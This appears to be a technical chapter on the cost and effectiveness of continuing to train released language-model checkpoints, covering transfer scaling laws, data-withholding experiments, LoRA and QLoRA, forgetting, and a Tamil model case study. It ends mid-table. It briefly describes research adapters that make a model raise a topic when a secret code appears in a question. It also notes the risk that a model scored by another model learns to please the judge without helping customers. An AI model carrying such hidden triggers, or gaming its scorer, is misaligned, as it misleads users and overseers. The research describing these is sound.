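*Code Llama* (2023) describes a much larger version of the comparison. Meta took Llama 2, which had trained on 2 trillion tokens, including 80 billion of code, and trained it on 500 billion more, mostly code. It also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the same architecture from random weights on the same 500 billion tokens. The model that started from Llama 2's weights needed 240 billion fewer of these tokens to reach the new model's final loss.

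The 2021 formula would have put the saving at only 4 or 5 billion tokens. Its failure isn't surprising, because the estimate extrapolates far beyond the formula's data and Llama 2 was trained on far more text and code than OpenAI's models. But it does make the formula unsuitable for planning a project with a modern checkpoint.

At the reference rates, training a model of this size on 240 billion tokens costs about 21,000 dollars, while Llama 2's own pretraining would cost about 177,000 dollars. The saving depends on the checkpoint already existing, because pretraining on general text just to make a code model would not have been worth the cost.

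How much a checkpoint helps also depends on the subject. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, took 15 checkpoints from the training of one 2.8-billion-parameter model, finetuned each on small samples from five sources, and fitted the loss with

$$L(p,f) = (A\,p^{-\alpha} + G)\,f^{-\beta} + E$$

where p is the number of pretraining steps and f the amount of finetuning data. E is the loss that always remains, as in the Chinchilla formula. G, which Barnett calls the transfer gap, stays the same however long pretraining lasts, so only finetuning data can reduce its effect. It was 0.17 for recent mathematics papers, 1.31 for a statistics textbook and 2.57 for an encyclopedia about an invented world. General text contains a great deal of mathematical writing, but it can't contain the biographies of people whom somebody made up afterwards. A company's internal records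 are closer to the invented encyclopedia in this respect.

The gap for the genome of a house cat was only 0.55. Barnett's explanation is that the sequence has little structure to learn, so training could not reduce the loss much. If so, the small gap does not show good transfer from English to DNA.

### Withholding a subject and giving it back

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured the saving more directly. They left a subject out of a model's training text, added it later and counted how much text the model needed to catch up. Their interest was safety, because some developers filter dangerous material out of their training text and want to know how easily a model can learn it later. The measurements are also useful to a team that wants to add a subject to a checkpoint.

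One experiment used twelve models, each pretrained with one kind of document removed: those about astronomy, those about the programming language Rust, or those in Chinese. Each kind was removed for models with 20, 60, 150 and 300 million parameters. All twelve then continued training on unfiltered text. Accuracy was the share of tokens requiring knowledge of the removed subject at which a model's top guess was right. Without Rust documents, the 300-million-parameter model scored 45%, compared with 70% for a model trained on everything. During continued training, it closed half the gap with 4.8% of the Rust tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy from random weights.

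Eleven of the twelve models closed half their gap with 1.9 to 7.5% of the tokens needed when starting from random weights. The largest Chinese model had closed only 42% of its gap when its run ended. The savings showed no clear trend with model size. The runs were short, though, and only one model closed three quarters of its gap.

A longer run with a 7-billion-parameter model gives some idea of the rest. The model closed half of its gap in Rust with 2.1% of the tokens, three quarters with 3.4% and nine tenths with 13%. But the filter had let through 3% of the Rust text, so the model had already trained on about 259,000 Rust tokens before the remaining text was added back. Counting those tokens raises the share at the halfway point from 2.1% to 28%.

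The filtered model regained the ability to write Rust more slowly than the ability to predict it. Marosi and Antal sampled ten answers to each of 212 programming tasks and checked whether they compiled, meaning that the computer could turn them into a program. At the start, 18% of the filtered model's answers compiled, against 45% for the unfiltered model. After 63 million tokens, the filtered model had closed more than three quarters of the gap in next-token accuracy, but only 17% of its answers compiled. It took 500 million tokens to reach 37%. Savings measured by loss or next-token accuracy can therefore look much larger than the savings on a skill that someone wants to use. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports a similar problem in chemistry, where pretraining loss kept falling as models and datasets grew but didn't always predict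 results on later tasks.

For the capitals of countries, Marosi and Antal kept the text unchanged but left the name of the capital out of the loss, so the model read every sentence but got no correction when it guessed the capital wrong. They put the names back into the loss at six points in the training of a 7-billion-parameter model, and ran the whole experiment twice with different random seeds. Ordinary models, which had the names in the loss from the beginning, took about 1.65 billion tokens to reach the target of giving the right capital a probability of 20%.

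| Tokens read before the corrections returned | Share of the ordinary model's tokens needed, first run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.54 billion | not reached | not reached |
| 0.76 billion | not reached | not reached |
| 1.07 billion | not reached | not reached |
| 1.52 billion | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| 2.15 billion | 11.0% | 12.3% |
| 3.36 billion | 1.8% | 1.1% |

"Not reached" means the model still fell short after another 592 million tokens, more than a third of what an ordinary model needed. So the general training was essential. A later checkpoint saved almost all of the training, while an early one saved little or nothing that the experiment could detect.

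Even the last of these checkpoints comes from very early in training compared with released models. It had been trained on about half a token per parameter, while Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 1,875. The trend suggests that a released checkpoint would need even less training, but nobody has run this experiment on a model trained for that long.

In a control experiment, Marosi and Antal shuffled the capitals, so that each country had a wrong but consistent one. A model starting from random weights needed 1.3 times as many tokens to learn the shuffled list as the real one, while a model starting from the last checkpoint needed 12 times as many. The pretrained model had therefore already learned something from the rest of the text about which city goes with which country. If pretraining had only made it a faster learner, both lists should have benefited about equally.

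The result was similar in chess. Some models were trained only on games without any checks. When first given a position with a check, they ranked the player's actual reply highest among the legal moves in 65 to 68% of games, compared with 68 to 71% for fully trained models.

These experiments also suggest how to choose a checkpoint for an unfamiliar subject. Testing the candidates on the subject may not help, because they may all score near zero. Among 207 runs that started from such low scores, the score correctly predicted which of two runs would need less training 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Loss on other text was right 77% of the time. The best predictor, at 85%, was how well an ordinary model with the same loss on other text did on the subject. For each unit by which that model's log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), exceeded the target, the training needed fell about tenfold in chess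 and web text and fourfold for strings that describe molecules.

A small amount of prior exposure to a subject also reduces the training needed later. Chess models that had received 3% of the withheld corrections during training later needed a quarter as much training as models that had received none. Most released checkpoints were trained on some text about most public subjects, so they should have this advantage too.

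### When pretraining hurts

Pretraining can also make the final model worse. When Hernandez and colleagues trained their smallest models, with about a million parameters, on more than 100 million characters of Python, the models that started from random weights did better than the pretrained ones. The pretrained models didn't catch up even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as a model that size can use well. The team called this ossification, because the weights seemed to have hardened and no longer adapted well. They said better training settings might have fixed it and large models might behave differently.

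*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) tested the suspicion that repeated text in pretraining contributes to ossification, and found that it could. The effect was large only in an extreme case, where 90% of training was spent on repeated tokens, and few developers would release a checkpoint trained that way. After finetuning, that model performed like one 1.6 times smaller.

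Long pretraining may be a more common cause. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, ran more than 450 experiments on models with up to a billion parameters, including further training on code and on mathematics. The loss followed

$$L = A\,D_1^{-\alpha_1}\,D_2^{-\alpha_2+\alpha_3\ln D_1} + E$$

where $D_1$ is the number of pretraining tokens and $D_2$ the number of tokens in the second stage. More pretraining gives the second stage a better start, but it also brings the exponent on $D_2$ closer to zero, so each further token helps less. With enough new text, a checkpoint with less pretraining should eventually overtake one with more.

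Liew and Kato looked for that reversal by training a very small model on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, but random variation between runs was too large to tell whether it occurred. They did find that training from random weights eventually worked better than enlarging a half-billion-parameter model to a billion parameters by copying its layers and then training it further. That kind of reuse is less common than continuing to train a checkpoint at its original size.

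*EvoLM* (2025) reports that the benefit of general pretraining for later, specialised training levelled off at about 80 to 160 tokens per parameter, and that performance on some tasks then got worse. Most of the released models described earlier are well past that range. This doesn't contradict Marosi and Antal's results, because they measured how soon a model reached a fixed level, and a checkpoint can get there quickly but still end up slightly worse after much more training.

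*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest estimate of when training from scratch overtakes starting from a checkpoint. It compared 2-billion-parameter models trained for a single language, starting either from random weights or from a multilingual checkpoint. The model that started from the checkpoint was better at first, but the one trained from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Larger models took longer to reach that point. In Meta's 7-billion-parameter experiment, the model that started from loaded weights was still ahead after 500 billion tokens of mostly code.

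A small team can afford to train as far as the crossover. At the reference rates, training a 2-billion-parameter model on 144 to 283 billion tokens costs 3,600 to 7,200 dollars, and the Puro-2B team used 1.4 trillion tokens. Finding enough text on one subject is harder. In the web text that Marosi and Antal used, astronomy made up 0.53% of the tokens and Rust 0.22%. With the same proportions, a collection as large as FineWeb would contain about 80 billion tokens on astronomy and 33 billion on Rust, too few in either case to reach the crossover without repetition.

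A small team is therefore most likely to overtake a pretrained checkpoint with a small model in a widely written language. Even then, the team has to compare its model with the best available checkpoint. In Longpre and colleagues' experiment, the checkpoint's training mix contained only 5% English and 1.4% of each other language tested. A checkpoint trained on trillions of tokens in the team's language would start much further ahead, and the experiment can't show when a new model would overtake it.

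### Distant languages and different tokenizers

For a language with little text, even a checkpoint trained on an unrelated language can help. In *Measuring Cross-lingual Transfer in Bytes*, de Souza, Almeida and colleagues (2024) pretrained models on English, Russian or Chinese and finetuned them on about 6 megabytes of text in another language. In most cases, pretraining helped as much as another 50 to 100 megabytes of text in the new language would have. For Spanish, the benefit was equivalent to 121 megabytes with English pretraining, 68 with Russian and 50 with Chinese. For Arabic, it was between 90 and 101 megabytes with all three. The models had only 65 million parameters, but the results suggest that a good part of what transfers isn't tied to any particular language.

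Longpre and colleagues found that similarity between languages matters more. They trained 2-billion-parameter models on two languages at once and measured how much each language helped or hindered the other. Pairs with the same script did clearly better on average than pairs with different scripts, and Urdu and Pashto did badly with every partner. The researchers think shared vocabulary explains much of the advantage of a common script. That may be why de Souza and colleagues saw a smaller advantage, since their models read raw bytes and had no such vocabulary.

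For Portuguese, which uses the Latin script and has many related languages, *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports substantial gains from a modest amount of further training on a strong multilingual base. The experiments on withheld subjects don't cover the harder case of a language with its own script and few relatives. Their only foreign language was Chinese, and the models that had to learn it used the same tokenizer as the models they were compared with. A team that replaces the tokenizer loses the old embedding table and, with it, part of the checkpoint's head start.

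## How finetuning a released checkpoint works and what it costs

Most teams that load a released checkpoint want it to do one particular job, and thousands of examples are usually enough for that. For example, a small software company might want a model to draft replies to customers' support questions. If it has 25,000 past conversations averaging 1,000 tokens each and trains on them twice, it trains on 50 million tokens in total.

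### Choosing a checkpoint

Memory usually limits how large a model a machine can run. The machine has to hold every parameter, so it needs memory equal to the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. At two bytes each, a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes and fits on a 24-gigabyte gaming card. A 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 gigabytes and needs two H100s.

Within that limit, larger models generally finetune better. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) finetuned models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on data from four business customers of their employer, the model-hosting company Baseten. On every dataset, the loss fell as model size grew. A mixture-of-experts model with 30.5 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active for each token, did about as well as a dense model with 8.5 billion, but it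 takes up far more memory.

Loss is a poor way to compare models from different developers. Before any finetuning, Meta's Llama models had a lower loss on some of the four tasks than Alibaba's Qwen models of similar size, but an AI judge gave Llama's answers lower marks. The software company would learn more by asking each candidate model a hundred real questions and reading the answers.

The company also has to choose between a base model and an instruction-tuned one, which can already answer questions and hold a conversation. With only 25,000 examples, it should probably take the instruction-tuned version, so it only has to teach the model about the product and the house style. A base model makes more sense for a team that has a lot of raw text to add or wants full control over how the model behaves. Suppose the company picks an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters.

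### Full finetuning

Full finetuning adjusts every weight by repeating the same step as pretraining, but on different data and with a low learning rate to keep the weights close to their loaded values. The loss also usually counts only the tokens of the reply, because the model doesn't have to learn to write customers' questions.

Full finetuning needs as much memory as pretraining, which is 112 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model, not counting activations. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) gives the same total. Because 112 gigabytes is eight times what the model needs to run, a GPU that runs it comfortably may not have enough memory to finetune it this way.

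### LoRA

Full finetuning turns each weight matrix W into W plus a change of the same size. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes W and builds the change from two much thinner matrices, B and A:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, then B is 4,096 by r and A is r by 4,096. The rank, r, is usually between 8 and 64, and the constant α, often 32, scales the change. At rank 16, A and B hold 65,536 numbers each, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of the 16,777,216 in W, or about 0.8% as many.

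The product BA is still a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, so every entry of W can change. But the entries can't change independently, because each row of BA is a weighted sum of the same 16 rows of A. B starts as all zeros, so the model begins training exactly as the team downloaded it.

The added matrices are called an adapter. Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter version has 32 layers with seven large matrices each, and a rank-16 adapter for all of them has about 40 million parameters. Only those 40 million need gradients and optimizer state, which take up 0.6 gigabytes, while the frozen weights take up 14 gigabytes.

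LoRA also saves arithmetic by skipping one of the three multiplications that full finetuning does at each matrix. The skipped multiplication calculates how each entry of W affects the loss, which LoRA doesn't need because W doesn't change. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), full finetuning of an n-by-n matrix takes $3n^2$ multiply-and-add steps per token, and LoRA takes $2n^2 + 6nr$. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, LoRA needs 67% as much arithmetic as full finetuning at rank 16 and 79% at rank 256. The saving in time can be smaller. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA sometimes ran slower than full finetuning, depending on the hardware and software.

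### QLoRA

With LoRA, the frozen weights take up nearly all the memory. QLoRA, a 2023 version of LoRA, stores each of these weights in 4 bits instead of 16. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the program divides the weights into small blocks, gives each block its own scaling factor, and rounds each scaled weight to the nearest of 16 levels. When it needs to multiply by a matrix, it converts the weights back to 16 bits, then discards the converted copy after the multiplication. The adapter stays at higher precision.

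| 7-billion-parameter model | Loaded weights (GB) | Gradients, optimizer state and adapter (GB) | Total before activations (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running it | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Full finetuning | 14 | 98 | 112 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 14 | 0.6 | 14.6 |
| QLoRA, rank 16 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 4.1 |

Scaling factors add a little memory to the last row, and activations add several gigabytes to each kind of training, depending on how long the examples are and how many are in each batch. Full finetuning of this model takes at least two H100s. LoRA fits on a 24-gigabyte gaming card if the batches are small, and QLoRA fits on a much cheaper card. With QLoRA, a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 40 gigabytes before activations and can train on one H100, while full finetuning would need at least fourteen H100s.

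Converting the weights takes extra time, and rounding them makes the model slightly worse before training begins. The software company has no reason to accept these drawbacks if it can rent an H100, which has plenty of memory for ordinary LoRA.

### Examples, training and testing

The company's old conversations need cleaning before they can be used for training. Some replies are wrong, some refer to features that no longer exist, and many contain customers' names and addresses. Someone has to remove the bad ones and put the rest into the format the checkpoint expects, which has its own markers for where the question ends and the reply begins. The company should also set aside a few hundred conversations for testing before it starts training.

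O'Neill and colleagues had a model draft new answers rather than using old replies as they stood. An evaluator graded each answer and explained what was wrong, and the model revised it until it passed. This produced four consistent datasets, and most of their runs used 5,000 examples. Using 15,000 examples instead of 5,000 lowered the loss by about 20% on a leasing task but only about 8% on a security task. In all twelve comparisons with equal numbers of training steps, 10,000 different examples gave a lower loss than 5,000 examples used twice as often. The average reduction was 16%.

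The most important setting is the learning rate. For LoRA, O'Neill and colleagues found that 0.001 worked well for every dense model from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, while full finetuning did best at about 0.00003. Thinking Machines Lab also found that LoRA needs a higher rate, but about 10 times higher rather than 33. Three times LoRA's best rate was too high for some of the larger models, whose loss rose again before training ended. Llama 3.1 8B finished 16 of its runs at that rate no better than before training.

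The number of passes through the data is harder to choose. In O'Neill and colleagues' runs with 5,000 examples, the loss on held-out examples was lowest after about two passes and then rose. After eight passes, it had risen by 40 to 120% on the harder tasks, yet the judge rated the answers at least as highly as before. The company could therefore easily pick the wrong checkpoint if it looked only at the loss. It should have people compare replies from several checkpoints without knowing which is which. It should also repeat the better settings with different random seeds, because differences between single runs are often due to chance, as Teke found with his Turkish model.

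### Serving the result

Full finetuning produces another 14-gigabyte model. LoRA produces an adapter of about 80 megabytes, which the company can add into the original weights, so the model runs as fast as before, or keep separate. Thinking Machines Lab points out that one server can hold a single copy of the original weights and apply a different adapter to each request. A hundred fully finetuned versions of the model would take up 1,400 gigabytes, while a hundred adapters plus one copy of the original would take up 22 gigabytes.

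An H100 rented at $3 an hour costs about $2,200 a month if it runs continuously. A company with a few hundred support questions a day would use only a small part of the GPU's capacity, so a cheaper one would be enough.

### What the computing costs

Full finetuning of a 7-billion-parameter model on 50 million tokens takes 6 × 7 billion × 50 million, or $2.1\times10^{18}$ FLOP. At the reference rates, that is about 1.5 GPU-hours and $4.50. Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens costs 300,000 times as much, because the cost is proportional to the number of tokens. LoRA reduces the finetuning cost to about $3.

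A price this low is realistic for small jobs. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained more than 40,000 LoRA adapters to test whether a model can learn to describe how finetuning has changed it. Each adapter taught a model something narrow, such as bringing up a certain topic whenever a question contained a secret code. Most trained on 270 questions and answers, and the rest on 100 short news stories. The models had 1 to 8 billion parameters, and each adapter took between 3 and 42 seconds of H100 time, which costs between 0.2 and 2.4 cents at $2 an hour. The full set cost roughly $365, or just under a cent per adapter.

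Goel and colleagues kept the cost down by training 8 or 16 adapters at once on a single GPU, with one shared copy of the frozen weights. In one part of the project, the training examples cost more than the training. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the example news stories for about $120, or 1.4 cents per set of 100, while training an adapter on a set cost about 0.2 cents.

Larger jobs can cost far more than the formula predicts. Park, Ko and Cho (2025), at the South Korean university KAIST, estimated the cost of finetuning several models to recognise nine kinds of security flaw in computer code, using 182,551 examples:

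| Model | Where it trains | Estimated training cost (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 1 rented RTX 3090 | 3.52 |
| CodeT5 | 4 rented A100s | 431 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 4 rented A100s | 2,304 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 rented A100s | 2,664 |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI's service | 9,798 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI's service | 30,618 |

The two OpenAI figures match the company's 2025 list prices of $8 and $25 per million training tokens, applied to 1.22 billion tokens. At the reference rates, fully finetuning a 7-billion-parameter model costs 9 cents per million tokens, or $108 for the same amount of text. The estimate for CodeLlama is 21 times that. Park and colleagues used older chips and batches of only four examples, so low utilisation probably explains much of the difference. A team that copies a script without checking its GPU utilisation could easily get a similar bill.

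OpenAI's price for GPT-4.1 is about 280 times the reference cost for a 7-billion-parameter model. However, GPT-4.1 is probably much larger, and the price covers OpenAI's software and staff as well as its chips. The customer doesn't get the weights and has to keep using OpenAI's service to run the model.

In Park and colleagues' test, finetuned CodeT5 identified the flaw, or its absence, 82% of the time. CodeBERT, one of the smallest models, scored 73% for less than $4. The larger models scored about 10%, no better than guessing among ten categories, but Park and colleagues hadn't finetuned them. The results therefore don't show whether spending thousands of dollars more would have helped.

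### What the rest of the project costs

The company will do more than one run. If it tries five learning rates with three random seeds each, the fifteen runs cost about $66 in total. It also has to load the model and get the software working, and an hour of that on two rented H100s costs more than the final run.

Examples written by another model are cheap too. At the price Goel and colleagues paid, rewriting the company's 25 million tokens of conversations would cost about $15, though using a stronger model would cost several times more. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) estimates that generating a short mathematics problem and its solution with Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model costs $0.0002. That estimate leaves out most of the solution's tokens, and including them at the paper's quoted price would bring the cost to $0.0006. Training a 4-billion-parameter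 model on the problem and solution costs about $0.00002 at the paper's rates, a thirtieth as much.

Labor is the main expense. An engineer paid $200,000 a year, as assumed earlier, costs about $96 an hour. Spending three minutes checking each of 1,000 examples would take 50 hours and cost $4,800, more than a thousand times the price of the final run. Checking all 25,000 would cost $120,000.

| Item | Cost (dollars) |
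|---|---|
| Final run | 4.50 |
| Fifteen trial runs | 66 |
| Rewriting the examples with a small commercial model | 15 |
| One engineer for four weeks, including checking 1,000 examples | 15,400 |
| Total | about 15,500 |

The four weeks are a guess, but even if the engineer finished in one, their pay would still be about 98% of the cost. So the company shouldn't choose a smaller model or skip a trial run to save money on training. If twice as many examples would improve the finetuned model, the company should decide whether to add them based on how long they take to find and check.

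### Reinforcement learning costs much more

Finetuning on examples requires a good answer to every question. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the tokens in the better answers more likely. Developers use this method mostly where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

Finetuning a model on its own answers costs more than finetuning it on ready-made ones because the model must generate each answer first, and most of the answers are used only for comparison. Haupt and colleagues estimate the cost for a 4-billion-parameter model that generates eight answers of 512 tokens to each question. Generating the answers takes $3.3\times10^{13}$ FLOP, at half the utilisation of ordinary training, and training on them takes another $1.0\times10^{14}$ FLOP. The total is about $0.0005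 per question, roughly 25 times the cost of training on one ready-made answer of ordinary length.

The cost of reinforcement learning depends heavily on the number and length of the answers. In one experiment, Thinking Machines Lab used about 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 answers to each. With a 7-billion-parameter model and 512-token answers, that would cost $40 to $155 at $3 per GPU-hour, assuming utilisation of 5 to 20%, one of the ranges that Denain and Wu give for reinforcement learning. Full finetuning on one written solution to each problem would cost about 45 cents. Models that reason at length write much longer answers, and at 8,192 tokens each, the cost rises to $620 to $2,500. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used 5.3 million answers to train its reasoning model R1-Zero. Generating and training on that many 8,192-token answers with a 7-billion-parameter model would cost $10,000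 to $41,000.

The model learns little from all that computing. Each answer is several thousand tokens long but receives only one score, from which Thinking Machines Lab estimates that the model learns about one bit of information. That is roughly a thousandth as much per token as it learns from a written example. The 320,000 answers in the mathematics experiment therefore supply at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million parameters, more than enough to store that information, and rank-1 LoRA learned as well as full finetuning in these experiments.

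The software company would do better to start by finetuning on examples, because it has no program that can tell a good support reply from a bad one. Another language model could score the replies, but the company would then pay for millions of judgements, and its own model might learn to write replies that score well without satisfying customers.

### How well LoRA matches full finetuning

In the best-known warning about LoRA, Biderman and colleagues found that low-rank adapters can perform worse than full finetuning. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers, then tested it on 164 programming problems. After four passes through the data, the model solved 36% of them with a rank-16 adapter, 42% at rank 64 and 50% at rank 256. Full finetuning also reached 50%, after eight passes. On school mathematics, LoRA came close at a lower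 rank, scoring 62% at rank 64 compared with 64% for full finetuning.

LoRA is based on the idea that a low-rank matrix can capture the useful changes to a model's weights. But they also found that full finetuning produced changes in their models with a rank 10 to 100 times higher than a typical adapter's.

A year later, Thinking Machines Lab reached a more favourable conclusion about LoRA. It compared ranks from 1 to 512 and tuned the learning rate separately for each. On datasets of ordinary size, LoRA's loss fell as fast as full finetuning's if the adapter covered every layer and had enough capacity for the data. Putting adapters only on the attention matrices, as many early users had done, worked clearly worse, even with the same number of trainable parameters. LoRA also did worse than full finetuning when batches were large.

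To judge capacity, Thinking Machines Lab assumes that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter and that a typical dataset contains at most about 1 bit of new information per token. By these rough figures, the software company's 25 million tokens of conversations hold up to 25 million bits, and a rank-16 adapter with 40 million parameters can store 80 million. But 20 billion tokens of raw text hold up to 20 billion bits, and even a rank-256 adapter for the same model can store only 1.3 billion.

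The adapter's limited capacity explains why LoRA does badly on very large datasets, but not all of Biderman and colleagues' results. Their programming examples held at most 73 million bits, and the rank-64 adapter had room for 320 million, yet it did worse than full finetuning even with tuned learning rates. Some of the disagreement may come from the measurements, because Thinking Machines Lab mostly compared losses, while Biderman and colleagues ran the programs that the models wrote. A small difference in loss can greatly affect whether a long program works.

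Later work mostly supports LoRA for jobs like the software company's. O'Neill and colleagues compared LoRA with full finetuning 72 times, and LoRA never had the lower loss. But it achieved a median of 98% of full finetuning's improvement, and the gap was smaller for larger models. LoRA did as well or better when the judge marked the answers. The judge isn't an independent test, because the training examples had been revised until they passed it, though this applies equally to both methods. With 5,000 examples, ranks above 64 brought almost no further benefit. In a separate test by Baseten with 30,000 examples, only ranks 1 and 4 did worse than full finetuning.

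The clearest recent result against LoRA comes from classifying prompts as safe or unsafe. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares 15 runs of each method on one model, and ten of the LoRA runs scored below the worst full finetuning run. The learning rate was part of the problem, since cutting it to a quarter of the planned rate raised LoRA's accuracy by 3.4 percentage points and full finetuning's by only 0.2. A team that copies its settings from another project therefore risks losing more accuracy with LoRA than with full finetuning.

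Researchers have proposed many variants meant to improve on LoRA. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) compares ten methods, including the original, and finds that they all reach about the same peak score when each uses a suitable learning rate. Tastan reports in *LoFT* that a newer version, which imitates full finetuning's optimizer more closely, narrows the gap. For a small team, trying a few learning rates with ordinary LoRA is simpler. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* gives instructions for reproducing the Thinking Machines Lab results with free software.

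Two models with equal scores can still differ in other ways. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that LoRA and full finetuning leave the weight matrices with very different structures. The company should test the model it plans to use, because results for one model may not hold for the other.

### Continued pretraining

Finetuning on examples works well for teaching a model a format, a style or a well-defined task. To teach it a whole subject or language, a team may need continued pretraining, which trains the model further to predict the next token in ordinary text, such as manuals, research papers or program code. Continued pretraining usually starts from a base model, which the team then has to finetune to follow instructions.

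The amount of text used for finetuning varies widely. Biderman and colleagues used between 250 million and 20 billion tokens, which would cost between $22 and $1,770 for a 7-billion-parameter model at the reference rates. For the same size of model, the 50 billion tokens that the EvoLM project used for some of its models would cost $4,400, and the 500 billion that Meta used for Code Llama would cost $44,000. That last figure is about a thirtieth of the cost of pretraining on 15 trillion tokens.

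Training on raw text is an expensive way to teach a skill that examples could teach. After full training on 20 billion tokens of Python code, Biderman and colleagues' model solved 26% of the programming problems. Eight passes through the programming questions and answers, which would cost about $52 at the reference rates, produced a score of 50%. The comparison favors the examples, because they resemble the test and GPT-4 helped write them. But examples are still the better first choice for a team mainly concerned with a specific task.

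LoRA is also a poor substitute for full training here. After training on 20 billion tokens of Python, the rank-256 adapter solved 22% of the problems, about as many as full training solved after 4 billion. When trained on mathematical web pages, LoRA peaked at 20% on school word problems, while full training reached 29%.

### What the model forgets

Training on new material can damage a model's existing abilities, because the same weights support many abilities and the new text provides no training signal to preserve the old ones. Biderman and colleagues measured this damage with three tests of common sense and school science. The table gives the model's average percentage score as it trained on more Python. Guessing would score about 33%.

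| Tokens of Python | Full training | LoRA, rank 256 | LoRA, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 billion | 62.5 | 64.4 | 64.5 |
| 1 billion | 62.5 | 64.3 | 64.5 |
| 4 billion | 59.9 | 63.6 | 64.4 |
| 8 billion | 58.3 | 63.0 | 64.0 |
| 20 billion | 54.5 | 61.7 | 63.5 |

The model lost eight points between the first row and the last with full training, but only one with the rank-16 adapter. A model trained with LoRA keeps more of its old abilities partly because it learns less of the new material.

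The mathematical web pages did much less harm. After full training on 20 billion tokens of them, the model still scored 61.8%, probably because the pages consist mostly of English sentences. This suggests that mixing ordinary text into the new material would limit the harm. EvoLM's developers did this when training the model that Haupt and colleagues start from, adding 8 billion tokens of general educational text to 42 billion of mathematics. The general text adds a fifth to the cost of training on the mathematics alone.

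Finetuning on a small set of examples can cause more forgetting than continued pretraining, because the model trains on the same narrow material repeatedly. On the three tests, the model fully finetuned on the programming questions scored 59.5% after one pass and 41.4% after sixteen. With the rank-64 adapter, the score fell from 65.2% to 51.0%.

O'Neill and colleagues found a similar loss after finetuning on a support task like the software company's. They tested whether an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model still followed general instructions, such as keeping to a word limit. It scored 78% before finetuning, 73% after full finetuning with two passes through the support examples, and 34% with eight passes. LoRA at rank 64 did not protect against this loss in these experiments. Training on any one of the four tasks also made the model worse at the other three, by 5 to 44 percentage points.

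Even if the software company only uses its model to draft support replies, it will want the model to follow instructions added later, such as a request for shorter answers. Two passes are therefore the safer choice, and some of the test questions should include instructions that don't appear in the examples. If the company keeps its LoRA adapter separate from the original weights, it can also switch the adapter off and use the unchanged downloaded model for other work.

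## Pretraining and finetuning compared on the same task

Direct comparisons are rare because few teams pretrain one model and finetune another for the same job. Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026) did both because they wanted a model that could chat in Tamil. *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B* describes the model they trained from random weights and a version of one of Google's free models that they finetuned for comparison. The pretrained model translated better, but the finetuned one gave more usable answers in conversation.

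### The model trained from scratch

Agaram has 2.53 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens, 58% of them Tamil and the rest mostly English, mathematics and code. The team had about $4,000 for the run and chose the model's size to give roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Pretraining took 149 hours on eight rented H100s and cost about $4,765.

The same computation would cost about $1,600 at the reference rates. The team paid about $4 per GPU-hour instead of $3, and the run's calculated utilisation is 18%, less than half the reference figure.

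This was the team's second model. The first, with 1.5 billion parameters, was weak at conversation, and its tokenizer had deleted every line break from the training text. Even after finetuning on three times as many conversations, it gave usable replies to only 8 of 100 test prompts, so the team started again from random weights. The two models together cost about $13,900 in computing credits and paid services. That excludes electricity, the team's time and two DGX Sparks (Nvidia desktop computers for AI work) that the team already owned.

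Preparing the text took longer than training on it. The available collections seemed to hold about 65 billion tokens of Tamil, but many of the collections came from the same web crawls, and removing near-copies left 16 to 19 billion. After further cleaning, 13.9 billion tokens of native Tamil remained. The training run therefore used the Tamil web text about twice and the best sources up to four times.

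The team also converted scanned books to text and wrote filters to remove damaged pages. One rule accounted for about half of all rejections, but when the team read 41 passages it had rejected, 37 were usable. The rule had looked safe because the team had measured only how rarely it rejected clean text.

Finetuning then turned the base model into a chatbot. The team opened an early version to the public for four days in October, and about two thirds of its replies in the first two days failed. For example, it answered "hi" with a looping list of its own topics and said, in Tamil, that it couldn't speak Tamil. The team rebuilt the finetuning data and trained the released version on 222,662 examples. Gemma 4 31B, a much larger free model from Google, wrote many of the replies in those examples, so even this project depended on released weights.

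### The finetuned Gemma, and the results

For the comparison, the team started from Gemma 4 E4B, an instruction-tuned model with 4.5 billion effective parameters by Google's count, or 8 billion including its embedding tables. They trained a LoRA adapter on one DGX Spark in one pass over 144,076 conversations and called the result Agaram-Gemma. The final finetuning run for their own model took nine hours on one rented H100 and cost about $48 including setup, so finetuning Gemma on a rented chip would probably also have cost tens of dollars.

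| | Agaram | Gemma 4 E4B, as downloaded | Agaram-Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into Tamil (chrF) | 56.9 | 49.3 | 40.2 |
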